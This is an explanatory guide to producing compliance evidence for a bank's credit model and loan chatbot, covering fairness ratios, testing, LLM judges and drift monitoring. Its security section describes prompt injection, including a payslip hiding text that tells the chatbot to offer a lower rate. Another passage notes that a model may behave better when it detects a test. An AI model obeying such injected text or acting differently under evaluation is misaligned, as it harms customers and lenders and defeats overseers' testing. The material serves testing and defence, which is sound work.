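| Good credit | Women ÷ men | 0.897 | Pass |
| Good credit | Men ÷ women | 1.115 | Pass |
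| Bad credit | Women ÷ men | 1.270 | Pass |
| Bad credit | Men ÷ women | 0.787 | Fail |

Mistakes like this are easy to make. *Debiasing Credit Scoring using Evolutionary Algorithms* (2021) uses the same dataset and puts the 499 men with good credit in the column for bad credit.

None of the four ratios is 0.818, probably because the tool never compared women with men. Venturalitica's tutorial connects "gender" to a column that combines sex with marital status and has four categories in use. *Group Fairness Metrics* describes a common approach for more than two groups, which is to take the lowest ratio between any two of them. Of the 50 men labelled divorced or separated, 30 had good credit (60%), as did 402 of the 548 men labelled single (73.4%). The ratio of those two rates is 0.818, so the gender check seems to have passed on a comparison between two groups of men.

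Even 0.897 is unsound as a finding about women. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository's *South German Credit* (2019), a corrected version of the dataset, that column does not reveal the borrowers' sex, because single men share a code with women who are or have been married. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) gives the same warning. The original documentation misled users about the codes, and researchers kept using German Credit to study gender bias. The hand calculation shows how the ratio works, but a bank should not treat a gender result from this dataset as evidence.

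### What the control must specify

Venturalitica's guide requires a metric, a threshold and an operator for each control, plus a group attribute for fairness checks. It has no field for the favourable outcome or the reference group, both of which users can set in AIF360.

The gap matters more because the tool can match columns automatically. Venturalitica's *Column Binding* page lists "approved" and "default" as synonyms for the target column, but a 1 normally means a good outcome for the applicant under "approved" and a bad one under "default". A compliance officer could apply one policy to two datasets and get ratios with opposite meanings.

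The bank's gender control should therefore contain at least this much:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Data | Model decisions on the held-out applications, with dataset version |
| Favourable outcome | `decision = approved` |
| Groups | Women (protected), men (reference), from the sex field on the application form |
| Formula | Women's approval rate ÷ men's approval rate |
| Limit | At least 0.80, with 0.80 itself a pass |
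| Reason for the limit | Credit committee paper, approver and date |
| Too few cases | Below a stated number in either group, report "not enough data" |
| Missing column | Report an error and block release |
| Action on failure | Block release and notify the model owner |
| Worked example | 54 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men approved must give 0.90 |

The worked example helps a developer catch mistakes in the control with little effort. Before using the control on real records, the developer runs it on a few made-up ones with a known answer. If the software counts refusals by mistake, it will return 46 ÷ 40 = 1.15 instead of the expected 0.90, and the developer will notice.

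The entry for a missing column deals with skipped checks. If a control lacks an input, such as the column of predictions, Venturalitica's tool silently skips it. The remaining controls may all pass, and a manager who sees only passes could assume that the skipped check passed too. An examiner needs the list of controls that should have run as well as the results of those that did.

A control's description can also differ from what the software calculates. In Venturalitica's *Full Lifecycle* guide, the class imbalance control requires the smaller class to make up at least 20% of the dataset. Bad loans make up 30% of the German Credit dataset, but the recorded result is 0.429, which is bad loans divided by good ones (300 ÷ 700). German Credit passes either way, but a dataset with 17% bad loans would break the written rule and still pass the check, because 17 ÷ 83 is just over 0.20.

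The stored value should then go into reports without anyone retyping it. The sample report text in Venturalitica's *60-Second Quickstart* gives an age disparity of 0.36, although the run on the same page produced 0.286.

### Who sets the threshold

Venturalitica divides the work between a compliance officer, who sets the limit, and an engineer, who tells the software which column holds which attribute. This is a sensible division, since neither can quietly change the whole check alone. The company also warns engineers not to lower the age threshold to 0.3 just to get a pass. (At 0.3 the age check would still fail, but the advice is good.)

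The threshold still needs a source. In the paper's example, the field for the reason behind the 0.80 floor contains "EEOC Four-Fifths Rule (1978)", referring to the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. DataRobot, a software vendor, places the rule in the US Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. It is a rule of thumb for spotting hiring procedures that deserve a closer look. In DataRobot's example, a company's model picks 60 of 70 male applicants (85.7%) and 5 of 30 female applicants (16.7%). The ratio of the female rate to the male rate is about 0.19, far below 0.80.

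An EU bank that relied on this rule would be using an American hiring guideline to justify a lending limit to a European regulator. The software would accept this weak justification. The tutorial gives no reason at all for the 0.50 limit in its age control, so readers can't tell why it allows a larger gap between age groups than between men and women.

Even in American lending, people dispute the emphasis on equal approval rates. Caro, Gillis and Nelson (2025) argue in *Differential Validity in Fair Lending* that fair-lending practice there has concentrated on differences in approvals and interest rates and neglected other disparities that affect access to credit. One is differential validity, where a score predicts better for some groups than for others. A bank could meet the 80% floor with a model that predicts little better than chance for women.

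The bank's credit committee would do better to start from what the limit allows. If 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and the model approves 600 men, a minimum ratio of 0.80 allows it to approve as few as 480 women. The committee has to decide whether it could justify approving 120 fewer women than men. It should also ask the developers what other models they could build. If another model predicts repayment equally well and has a ratio of 0.93, the bank will struggle to explain why it chose one at 0.81, even though both pass. The committee should record its reasons, and any objections from the people it consulted, alongside the limit.

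### The 38% figure

Some tools that governments recommend also use borrowed measures. In *Risky Analysis*, a report for the non-profit World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2023) found a problem of this kind in more than 38% of the AI governance tools they reviewed. The figure applies only to those tools, though people sometimes repeat it as if it covered all AI governance tools.

VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds* gives the sample size as 18 tools, so 38% is about seven tools. Kaye and Dixon concentrated on tools that governments and multilateral bodies published, promoted or catalogued. Their definition of a tool included practical guidance and questionnaires as well as software. The sample doesn't support an estimate for commercial platforms that a bank might buy.

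A tool counted as faulty if it mentioned, recommended or incorporated at least one of three measures that earlier research had found problematic when used out of context or for unsuitable purposes. The three were the four-fifths rule outside US employment, and SHAP and LIME, two methods for estimating which inputs drove a model's output. Including tools that only mentioned a measure makes the criterion broad, since a document can name a measure without causing anyone to misuse it. The tools' makers could raise this objection, though they don't seem to have published a reply.

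Still, the paper's underlying complaint is fair. It found that some publishers of governance tools had not assessed the tools' quality, and that those that had did not always follow a recognised standard. At least 12 entries in the OECD's large public catalogue of tools also involved the measures the paper criticises. A bank that takes a metric from an official catalogue should therefore check it as carefully as one from a vendor.

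### The case for computational compliance

Although much can go wrong in a single ratio, Marino and Lane (2026) argue in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* that people won't be able to keep up if compliance is left to them. AI systems can contain dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, and some change continually as new data come in, so a system may have changed by the time experts finish assessing it. Hiring more experts doesn't solve this, and a company that sells in several countries has to repeat the work for each set of rules.

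They propose two programs. The Inspector examines the system and reports any breach, and the Mechanic repairs it, for example by cleaning a dataset or retraining a model. The Inspector then checks the repair, and the process repeats until the Inspector finds nothing wrong. An auditor or regulator could run the Inspector while the developer kept the Mechanic, which would provide an outside check without exposing all of the developer's code.

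This is a blueprint, and Marino and Lane acknowledge that it is demanding. The Inspector needs complete and current information, some of it from unverified suppliers. Its output has to identify the faulty dataset and the exact provision it breaches, because the Mechanic can't do much with a single compliance score. Wrongly passing a system is worse than wrongly failing one, since it leaves the harm in place. Existing programs tend to examine either the documents or the models and data, and nobody has yet combined them into an Inspector that covers everything.

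The argument about speed is convincing for checks such as the bank's approval ratio, which software can recalculate every night for almost nothing and a committee could not. It is weaker for a credit model that the bank retrains once a year, because people have plenty of time to review it. Automatic repair is also riskier than automatic inspection. If the Inspector counted bad credit as the favourable outcome, it would report 0.787 for German Credit, and the Mechanic would alter data that are above the floor when the ratio is calculated correctly. An unplanned repair could also trigger a new conformity assessment under the AI Act.

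Marino and Lane accept that a more basic objection also threatens their project. Many legal duties depend on words such as "appropriate", and people can reasonably disagree about whether a system meets them. If compliance has real grey areas, there is no set of correct answers for grading the Inspector. Their proposed benchmark relies on human experts to label systems as compliant or not, so it would inherit the experts' disagreements. Even for technical properties, many questions about measurement are "still unsolved research", according to a speaker in Tech Policy Press' *How To Assess AI Governance Tools* who was discussing work on NIST's AI risk framework.

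For example, software can only partly check whether a bank meets the Act's duty of human oversight. It can confirm that the bank has named its overseers, that they finished their training and that the override button works, and it can count overrides. But if loan officers override 2% of the model's scores, that could mean the model is good and they rarely need to, or that they approve whatever appears on the screen. Requiring them to override at least 5% would only push them to reverse sound decisions.

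For this duty, the bank could have an experienced reviewer watch officers at work, read a sample of their decisions and write a judgement with reasons. The format that Cilla Ugarte and colleagues propose allows this, because a control's evaluation method can be fully or partly manual. The software would check that the review exists, is recent and was done by someone who doesn't report to the head of lending. The reviewer's judgement of whether the oversight was appropriate would remain an opinion, and the record should present it as one.

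## Test the system so that the result counts as evidence

Even an excellent score on the bank's controls can mean very little. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an app that claims to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, with 99.8% accuracy. Melanoma is so rare that one that always answered "no melanoma" could score about as well across the whole population.

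### What turns a score into evidence

Suppose the bank also has a chatbot that answers customers' questions about its loans, which it built on a large language model (LLM) from an outside supplier. A developer tests the chatbot and reports a score of 97.5%. For this to count as evidence, the record needs more:

| The record needs | For the loan chatbot |
|---|---|
| A claim that the test could disprove | "Fewer than 3% of answers misstate a fee, rate or condition" |
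| Test cases that represent the use | 1,000 questions drawn at random from customers' messages, spelling mistakes included |
| A fixed version | The LLM's version and settings, the bank's instructions to it, and the documents it searches |
| A recorded method | Who or what marked the answers, by which rules, and how often each question ran |
| A measure of uncertainty | 25 wrong answers, or 2.5%, with a 95% interval of about 1.7% to 3.7% |
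| Enough material to repeat the test | The questions, answers, marks and code |

These figures don't support the claim. The error rate is below 3%, but the interval extends to 3.7%, so the bank must either test more questions or make a weaker claim.

A validator who repeats the test won't get the same answers word for word, because an LLM's output can vary between runs. The error rate should still be similar. If it isn't, the validator can check the stored answers to see whether marking errors caused the difference.

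*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes loose record-keeping at the bank BNP Paribas. Engineers ran the tests from a command line and brought a summary slide to the approval meeting. When a reviewer asked about a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, somebody had to search a 209-line log to find the ten responses it was based on. If five of the ten were satisfactory, the 95% interval runs from about 19% to 81%, which is too wide to be very useful.

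VERA is an open-source dashboard in which a reviewer can open any score to see the tests and a sample response. Each export identifies the run that produced it. In a small study, ten people took an average of 30 seconds to answer questions with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the raw files first, though, so practice may explain some of the gain. Most participants were also research staff, not compliance reviewers.

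### Accuracy

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy". Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that, as of April 2026, no adopted standard, benchmark, guideline or court case explained what level is appropriate. They expect the draft European standard on accuracy to set out procedures but leave providers to choose the metrics, decide how to balance them, find representative data and set a pass mark.

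These choices can change which model looks better. Suppose that, out of 1,000 applicants, model A rejects 100 who would have repaid and accepts 20 who would not. Model B rejects 40 who would have repaid and accepts 50 who would not. B is more accurate, with 90 mistakes against A's 120. But if a lost customer costs the bank 1 unit and a bad loan costs 5, A's mistakes cost 200 units and B's cost 290. Creditworthy applicants would prefer B because it rejects fewer of them. The bank should record why it chose its model.

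Test data for credit models also leaves out everyone the bank refused, because the bank knows who repaid only among the people it lent to. If a new model would approve some of the people who were refused, the test can't show whether they would have repaid. The test supports only the claim that the model predicts repayment among applicants like those the bank has approved before.

The hard part of testing a chatbot is deciding whether an answer is right. The *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), suggests splitting long answers into separate claims. If a complete answer about early repayment contains five facts, and the chatbot makes four claims, three of them correct, its precision is 3 ÷ 4 = 75% and its completeness is 3 ÷ 5 = 60%. The bank may want to fail any answer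 that gets the interest rate wrong, however good the rest is.

When there is no reference answer, testers can check whether the chatbot's claims agree with the bank's documents. This is usually called "faithfulness", but metrics define it in two ways. Some require the documents to support each claim, while others require only that the documents don't contradict it. If the chatbot promises free early repayment and the documents don't mention early repayment, the claim fails the first kind of test and passes the second.

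### Subgroups, robustness and security

A large test can still contain few people from a particular group. In the worked example for the bank's gender control, the model approved 54 of 100 women and 60 of 100 men, a ratio of 0.90, which passes the bank's floor of 0.80. With samples this small, the 95% interval runs from about 0.71 to 1.15, so the true ratio could easily be below the floor. With 1,000 women and 1,000 men approved at the same rates, the interval is about 0.83 to 0.97, entirely above the floor, so the pass is evidence that the model meets it.

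Testers can also change one attribute, such as the applicant's sex, and see whether the decision changes. IMDA calls this perturbation testing. It works well for an LLM that reads application letters, but a credit model that never receives the applicant's sex will always pass, even if it penalises part-time work and most part-time applicants are women. The bank therefore also needs to compare groups.

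**Robustness** tests check how a system handles messy inputs. In a Singaporean project, the testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries to an anti-money-laundering assistant and introduced missing values, numerical errors and logical errors. A bank could test its credit model in the same way by entering a monthly income in the annual income field. The right response is usually a request to check the form, and a confident score would be a failure.

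**Security.** LLM applications are open to prompt injection, in which an attacker gives the model instructions that override the developer's. The attacker can type them directly or hide them in material that the application reads, such as a payslip with invisible text telling the chatbot to offer a lower rate. Ready-made test sets exist for both kinds. Advai, a British testing firm, ran 300 prompts from one public set and 100 from another against CheckMate, a WhatsApp service that checks suspected scams. It then had people write 386 more. According to IMDA, these context-specific tests were essential for finding weaknesses unique to CheckMate's use.

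Red-teamers look for failures and change their approach according to what the system does. Software can do some of this work. PRISM Eval's tool, for example, sent prompts to Changi Airport's chatbot, scored the replies and refined the prompts to get worse replies. A successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but it doesn't show how often ordinary customers will encounter it, because red-teamers behave differently. Testers should also count wrongful refusals, as they did at Changi Airport, because a loan chatbot that refused every question would resist every attack.

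### Test the model or the whole application

Test results published by the LLM's supplier don't cover the bank's instructions to the model, the documents it searches or the filters that block certain messages, and any of these can cause a wrong answer. If the bank has fine-tuned the model (trained it further on its own examples), that may also have weakened the supplier's safeguards. Evidence about the chatbot should therefore come mainly from tests of the finished chatbot. Testing the LLM alone is useful when the bank is choosing between suppliers.

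Testing the parts of an application separately helps explain why it fails. At Changi General Hospital, an application reads medical reports and recommends how to monitor each patient. The testing firm Softserve first compared the application's final output with a doctor's answer. Softserve then checked whether the application had extracted the right facts, and used the decision tree in the medical guideline to determine what it should have recommended based on those facts. Wrong facts point to a fault in reading the reports. If the facts are right but the recommendation is wrong, that suggests a fault in applying the guideline. IMDA recommends such tests even when the outputs look fine, because an application can give a correct answer after retrieving irrelevant documents.

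The credit model is also part of a wider application that includes the loan officers. Suppose the model approves 600 of 1,000 men and 540 of 1,000 women, and officers then approve 60 of the men and 10 of the women it refused. The ratio of women's approval rate to men's falls from 0.90 to 550 ÷ 660 = 0.83, a drop that a test of the model alone would miss.

### How much a clean run proves

Suppose the bank asks its chatbot 300 questions and finds no failures. The true failure rate is probably not zero, since a rare fault could easily fail to appear in 300 tries. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is

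(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which the chance of n clean trials is 5%. At any higher rate, a clean run would be less likely than that. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 clean trials support only the claim that the failure rate is below 1%.

| Clean trials | The failure rate is probably below |
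|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 50 | 6% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

IMDA suggests at least 30–50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100–200 for a wider one. That is enough to start looking for faults, but it provides weak evidence. A chatbot that answers 50 questions about early repayment correctly could still get 6% of such questions wrong. Even one failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

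A test needs about 92,000 prompts to have a 99.99% chance of catching a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time. This number is easy to underestimate. A guest article in the AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) puts it at about 10,000, and IMDA repeats the figure, but 10,000 prompts would give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure even once.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent random samples of the system's use. If a tester writes 30 questions and has an LLM rephrase each one ten times, the 300 results may provide little more evidence than 30 would. The formula doesn't apply to red-teaming, because each attempt depends on the ones before.

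### Correct for errors by an LLM judge

People can't mark 100,000 answers, so testers often use a second LLM as a judge. The judge will miss some bad answers and flag some good ones. Its sensitivity is the share of bad answers it flags, and its specificity is the share of good answers it passes.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a correction that statisticians have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests. They apply it to the share of correct answers, but it works equally well for failures:

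corrected rate = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 8% of the chatbot's answers:

(0.08 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.03 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 3.5%

The corrected rate is less than half the reported one because good answers far outnumber bad ones. Out of 1,000 answers, about 35 are bad, and the judge flags 32 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the 965 good answers, or 48, for a total of 80 flagged answers.

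When failures are common, the raw figure can be too low. With this judge, it is too high if the true rate is below a third and too low if the true rate is above a third. An attack that works half the time would appear to work 47.5% of the time.

To find the judge's sensitivity and specificity, people have to mark a sample of answers, and a small sample leaves a lot of uncertainty. Suppose the 8% came from 1,000 answers, and people had marked a separate sample of 100 bad and 100 good ones. The best estimate of the corrected rate is 3.5%, but Lee and colleagues' formula gives a 95% interval from 0 to about 8%, so the bank could not claim a failure rate below 5%.

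Most of that uncertainty comes from the false alarms, so the bank should focus on marking more good answers. With 1,000 of them, the interval shrinks to about 1% to 6%. Lee and colleagues suggest marking about ten of each kind first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction. GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments from reviews of scientific papers made similar points. On 164 pairs labelled by people, it correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (0.871) and 91 of 94 different ones (0.968). The study then used these rates to correct the results for 65,704 pairs, assuming the rates stayed constant. It calculated the uncertainty by resampling whole papers instead of individual pairs, because pairs from the same paper tend to be alike. A bank could resample whole groups of rephrased questions in the same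 way.

The correction is unreliable when the judge is inaccurate. If sensitivity and specificity are both 0.60, the correction divides by only 0.20, which makes any error in the numerator five times as large. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this instability and notes that reusing the measured sensitivity and specificity for another model assumes the judge makes the same errors on both models. A bank that switches to a new LLM should therefore have people mark a fresh sample.

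### Singapore's testing programme

Singapore has done more than most countries to develop tests that companies can use. IMDA's non-profit subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, maintains two sets of tools. The older set, AI Verify, combines a process checklist based on 11 governance principles with software that tests conventional models for fairness, explainability and robustness. The bank could use it on the credit model. Project Moonshot, launched in 2024, runs benchmarks and red-teaming on LLMs and the applications built on them, so it would suit the chatbot.

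The AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing* shows how Moonshot works. The user connects the application, picks a test such as data disclosure, connects a judge model (GPT-4o in the example), chooses the number of prompts and runs the test. Moonshot then produces a report and a grade from A to E. An A based on only a few prompts is weak evidence, so the bank should also download the detailed results file and keep it with the grade.

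The foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. It paired 17 organisations that had built or deployed generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 participants were from Singapore and the rest from eight other jurisdictions. The applications had to be live or on their way to launch, and an outside firm had to test each application itself, not just the LLM inside it.

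The participants worried most about accuracy and robustness, followed by industry-specific rules and unsafe content. For example, PwC tested a Standard Chartered application that drafted emails to wealthy clients. PwC measured how often the drafts contained invented or contradictory statements, and how similar they were when the inputs stayed the same.

Most tests used a few hundred cases, although two testers ran tens or hundreds of thousands. Many projects took 50–100 hours of work over two to four weeks. The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 reported. Public benchmarks were little help except in testing for unsafe content, because they don't cover a particular hospital's records or bank's products. Either 13 or 14 projects used an LLM as judge (the report's text and table differ), usually with people checking its work.

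IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. The pilot is therefore good evidence about how companies test and what they find difficult, but it can't show whether the 17 applications were safe or accurate.

A permanent version of the sandbox opened on 7 July 2025 and was still running in 2026, according to the OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). IMDA published version 1.0 of its Starter Kit in January 2026, after more than 60 companies had commented on a draft. The draft covered the risks of hallucination, unsafe content, data leaks and adversarial prompts. The final version added bias in decisions, which matters most for lending. IMDA offers no standard benchmark for bias, because each use needs its own definition of fairness. Benchmarks on Singapore's laws and general facts were still in development. In May 2026, Singapore added case studies to its separate framework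 for AI agents, according to the AI Verify Foundation's *Resource Library*.

### Benchmarks mapped to the AI Act

Singapore starts from the application and its risks. In *COMPL-AI Framework*, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) started instead from the EU AI Act. They derived 18 technical requirements from six ethical principles in the Act and found existing benchmarks for 12. There was no agreed way to measure some of the others, such as explainability.

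Guldimann and colleagues ran the COMPL-AI suite on 12 well-known LLMs. The smaller models generally did poorly on robustness and safety, and almost all the models had trouble with fairness and diversity. Some of the benchmarks were weak, and the researchers call the privacy tests simplistic and brittle. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software and that its results have no legal force.

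ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are rebuilding their *COMPL-AI* test suite, according to the project's current page. The suite now runs on Inspect, a testing framework from the UK's AI Security Institute, and the developers are revising which benchmarks belong to which requirement. The page lists benchmarks for nine requirements and none for privacy. Some scoring methods have also changed. For example, the old suite scored multiple-choice questions using the probabilities the model assigned to each option, while the new one uses the model's written answer. The developers warn against comparing old and new scores, even on the same benchmark. A bank that stored a COMPL-AI score in 2024 should therefore have stored the suite's version with it.

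VERA uses the COMPL-AI requirements and adds a summary score called the Trust Factor, a weighted average of cyber resilience (35%), toxicity (25%), privacy (20%) and robustness (20%). A model that scored 0.30 on cyber resilience and 0.95 on the rest would get 72 out of 100, just inside the top band, which starts at 70. VERA lists the worst requirements first, so a careful reader would see the weakness in cyber resilience. Quériaux and colleagues describe the bands as policy choices and the scores as technical proxies, not legal conclusions, but an approval committee that sees only the 72 could easily forget these limits.

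These suites test general-purpose LLMs, so they are no use for the credit model, and they cover only one component of the chatbot. Even for LLMs, the coverage is uneven. *Bench-2-CoP* (2025) compares popular benchmarks with the risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models and describes the field as dominated by performance tests.

### Whether benchmarks measure what they name

A benchmark called "fairness" might mostly measure how well a model follows formatting instructions. A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the thing it claims to measure. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 LLM benchmarks for this property, all from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024.

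Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. About a fifth did not define what they were measuring, and 47.8% of the definitions given were contested. The definition of "harmlessness", for example, is contested, so a bank that reports a high harmlessness score should state what counted as harm.

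The tasks often differed from real work. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and 12.3% used only data that were easy to get. Bean and colleagues note that exam questions for students without calculators use convenient numbers, so a good score doesn't predict how an LLM will handle larger numbers. A loan chatbot that can add 200 and 300 might still miscalculate a monthly payment of €487.63.

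The review's coding required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same article was only moderate. It also stops in 2024, so it doesn't cover the newest benchmarks. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examines 56 benchmarks using two ideas from psychology. Scores on two tests of the same ability should rise and fall together (convergent validity), and they should be less closely related to scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity). If a model's "fairness" score rises mainly when its general knowledge score does, the benchmark may not be measuring fairness.

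A bank can check the benchmark without repeating this research, by reading 50 of its questions and judging whether customers would plausibly send them to the bank's chatbot. If few qualify, the score doesn't belong in the evidence for the chatbot, whatever the benchmark is called.

### How good tests give wrong answers

Even a well-designed test can mislead if the model has already seen the questions. Bean and colleagues warn that reusing old exams and benchmarks makes it more likely that an LLM's training data contained them. The model may then reproduce an answer that it couldn't have worked out. COMPL-AI's developers give this contamination as one reason for replacing their benchmarks. The bank can reduce the problem by writing new questions and keeping them private. A customer who applies twice can appear in both the credit model's training data and its test data, so the bank should check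 that none do.

A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would in use, which is another reason to follow IMDA's advice to make test prompts resemble real ones.

Developers can also get a pass by luck if they try repeatedly. Suppose an unsuitable model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. Over ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The developer may not intend to cheat, since trying ten versions and keeping the best is a normal way to build a model. The solution is to choose the version using one dataset and test it once on another that nobody has used. For an LLM application whose answers vary, IMDA recommends checking the average, minimum and maximum across runs. The record should include the number of runs, because a reader can't interpret the best score without it.

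Changing the threshold for passing after the test has a similar effect. IMDA advises companies to set thresholds beforehand, but it lets them relax one afterwards if they document evidence to support the change, such as evidence that another safeguard limits the harm. Article 9 would make this risky for a high-risk system in the EU. If the bank has a good reason to change a threshold, it should approve the new one, then rerun the test on fresh data.

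Finally, a result can go out of date without anyone noticing. The LLM's supplier may release an update, or a developer may add a line to the chatbot's instructions to fix a complaint. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after significant changes like these, because fixing one fault can cause another. The bank should compare individual answers as well as the error rate. An update that corrects 20 answers out of 1,000 but makes 18 previously correct ones wrong would lower the error rate from 2.5% to 2.3%, even though the new errors could include answers about missed payments.

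## Monitor the system in use and keep its logs

A pre-release test covers one version of a system and one set of cases. A year after launch, the bank's credit model may face different applicants, a weaker economy or an altered data feed, but the stored test result will still be a pass. Monitoring adds evidence about the cases the model handles now.

To monitor the model, the bank chooses signals, sets a baseline for each, collects events from the live system and sets alarms. When an alarm goes off, someone investigates, records a decision and, if the law requires it, reports an incident.

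### Choose the signals

Drift can affect a system's inputs, outputs or performance:

| Signal | For the credit model | When the bank knows |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Applicants' incomes, ages and existing debts | Same day |
| Outputs | Scores, approval rates, ratio of women's approval rate to men's | Same day |
| Performance | How many approved borrowers default, compared with the prediction | About a year later |

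Lenders have to wait to find out whether a model's predictions were right because borrowers take time to default. Lenders usually count a customer as defaulting after three missed payments in a 12-month cycle, according to du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures*. If a model gives 100 new customers an average default risk of 5%, the bank expects five defaults but can't check until the 12 months are over. Even then, 100 customers are too few to test the prediction well. If the prediction was right, there would still be about a 6% chance of nine or more defaults.

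In the meantime, the bank has to rely on inputs and outputs, which are indirect evidence. A change in inputs may do no harm. If more people with high incomes apply, for example, the model may predict their repayment as well as before. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents a method meant to separate harmful changes from harmless ones by measuring how much several predictive models disagree about new cases. The method raised few false alarms when the data changed harmlessly.

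Performance can also fall while the inputs look normal. *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) gradually changed the data for a classifier until its precision, the share of its positive predictions that were correct, fell from 0.78 to below 0.70. None of the monitors that worked without true outcomes gave a reliable warning. A monitor that received true outcomes instantly went off soon after the decline began, but with the delays of months or years that are realistic in mental health, it did not go off before the simulation ended.

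Better software can't fully solve this. If interest rates rise and people with the same incomes and jobs as before start to miss payments, their applications look no different, so the bank has to wait for repayment data. It can get an earlier but rougher signal by counting missed first payments.

The bank should monitor inputs and outputs separately because changes in inputs can cancel out in the output. As du Pisanie and colleagues point out, one change may raise applicants' average predicted risk while another lowers it. An analyst who looks only at the average will wrongly conclude that the applicants are the same as before.

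### Set a baseline and measure the change

The baseline should describe the same population as the live data. The credit model's training data include only people the bank lent to, so comparing them with data on all new applicants could set off an alarm on the first day. All applications from the months before launch would be a better baseline. The bank should also keep the baseline fixed, because it could miss a slow change for years if it compared each month's data only with the previous month's.

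The most common measure of change in credit scoring is the population stability index (PSI). The bank sorts applicants into bins, such as income bands, and compares each bin's share of applicants with its share in the baseline:

PSI = sum over bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share ÷ expected share)

| Income band | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual ÷ expected) | Product |
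|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5 | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.063** |

A fall in one band adds to the total just as a rise does, so the PSI doesn't show whether applicants have become richer or poorer. It also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one of the two periods, so the software needs a rule for empty bands.

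By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. These cut-offs ignore the number of applicants. Even if the population had not changed, a PSI of 0.063 or more would occur roughly one time in five with 50 applicants, but almost never with 1,000.

du Pisanie and colleagues describe how to calculate a cut-off that allows for this. A computer draws thousands of samples of the right size from the baseline shares, calculates the PSI of each, and finds the value that only 5% of them exceed. For these income bands, the cut-off is about 0.12 with 50 applicants and 0.006 with 1,000.

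With very large samples, a statistical test can detect changes too small to matter. In one example, the share of men among 100,000 customers rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test flags the change as significant, although few banks would rebuild a model because of it.

The bank therefore has to decide how large a change matters, and other measures can help. The two periods overlap by 90%, which is the sum of the smaller share in each band (40% + 30% + 20%). The largest relative change is 50%, because the high-income band grew from 20% to 30% of applicants. A credit committee may find these figures easier to discuss than a PSI of 0.063.

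### Collect the events

Drift measures use totals, but a complaint or an investigation usually starts with one applicant, so the bank needs a log entry for each decision. For a loan application, it could contain:

- the time and the application number
- the model version
- the input values as the model received them
- the score and the approval cut-off in force
- the officer's decision, with the reason for any override

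It isn't enough to look up the inputs later, because the customer's income or credit record may have changed since the decision.

CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft European standard for logging, sets a useful test for completeness. Logs should let an authority or the provider reconstruct how the system was working and verify that it matched the version on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. The draft also counts an expected change that doesn't happen as an event, so the bank should log when the nightly file from the credit bureau fails to arrive.

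### Set alarms that people can handle

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to each check, so running more checks produces more false alarms. If the bank runs 20 independent checks and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it runs them every day, it can expect about 30 false alarms a month.

A simple remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of checks. Each of the 20 checks then uses a level of 0.25%, and the chance of any false alarm falls to about 5%. However, the checks also miss more real changes.

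Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, simulated 30 days of monitoring on a public dataset with no drift. With a cut-off of 0.2 and daily batches of 50 records, the PSI raised alarms on all 30 days. It raised alarms on about 12 days with batches of 150 records, and on fewer than two with batches of 200. A bank that gets 50 applications a day should therefore combine at least a week's applications before calculating the PSI.

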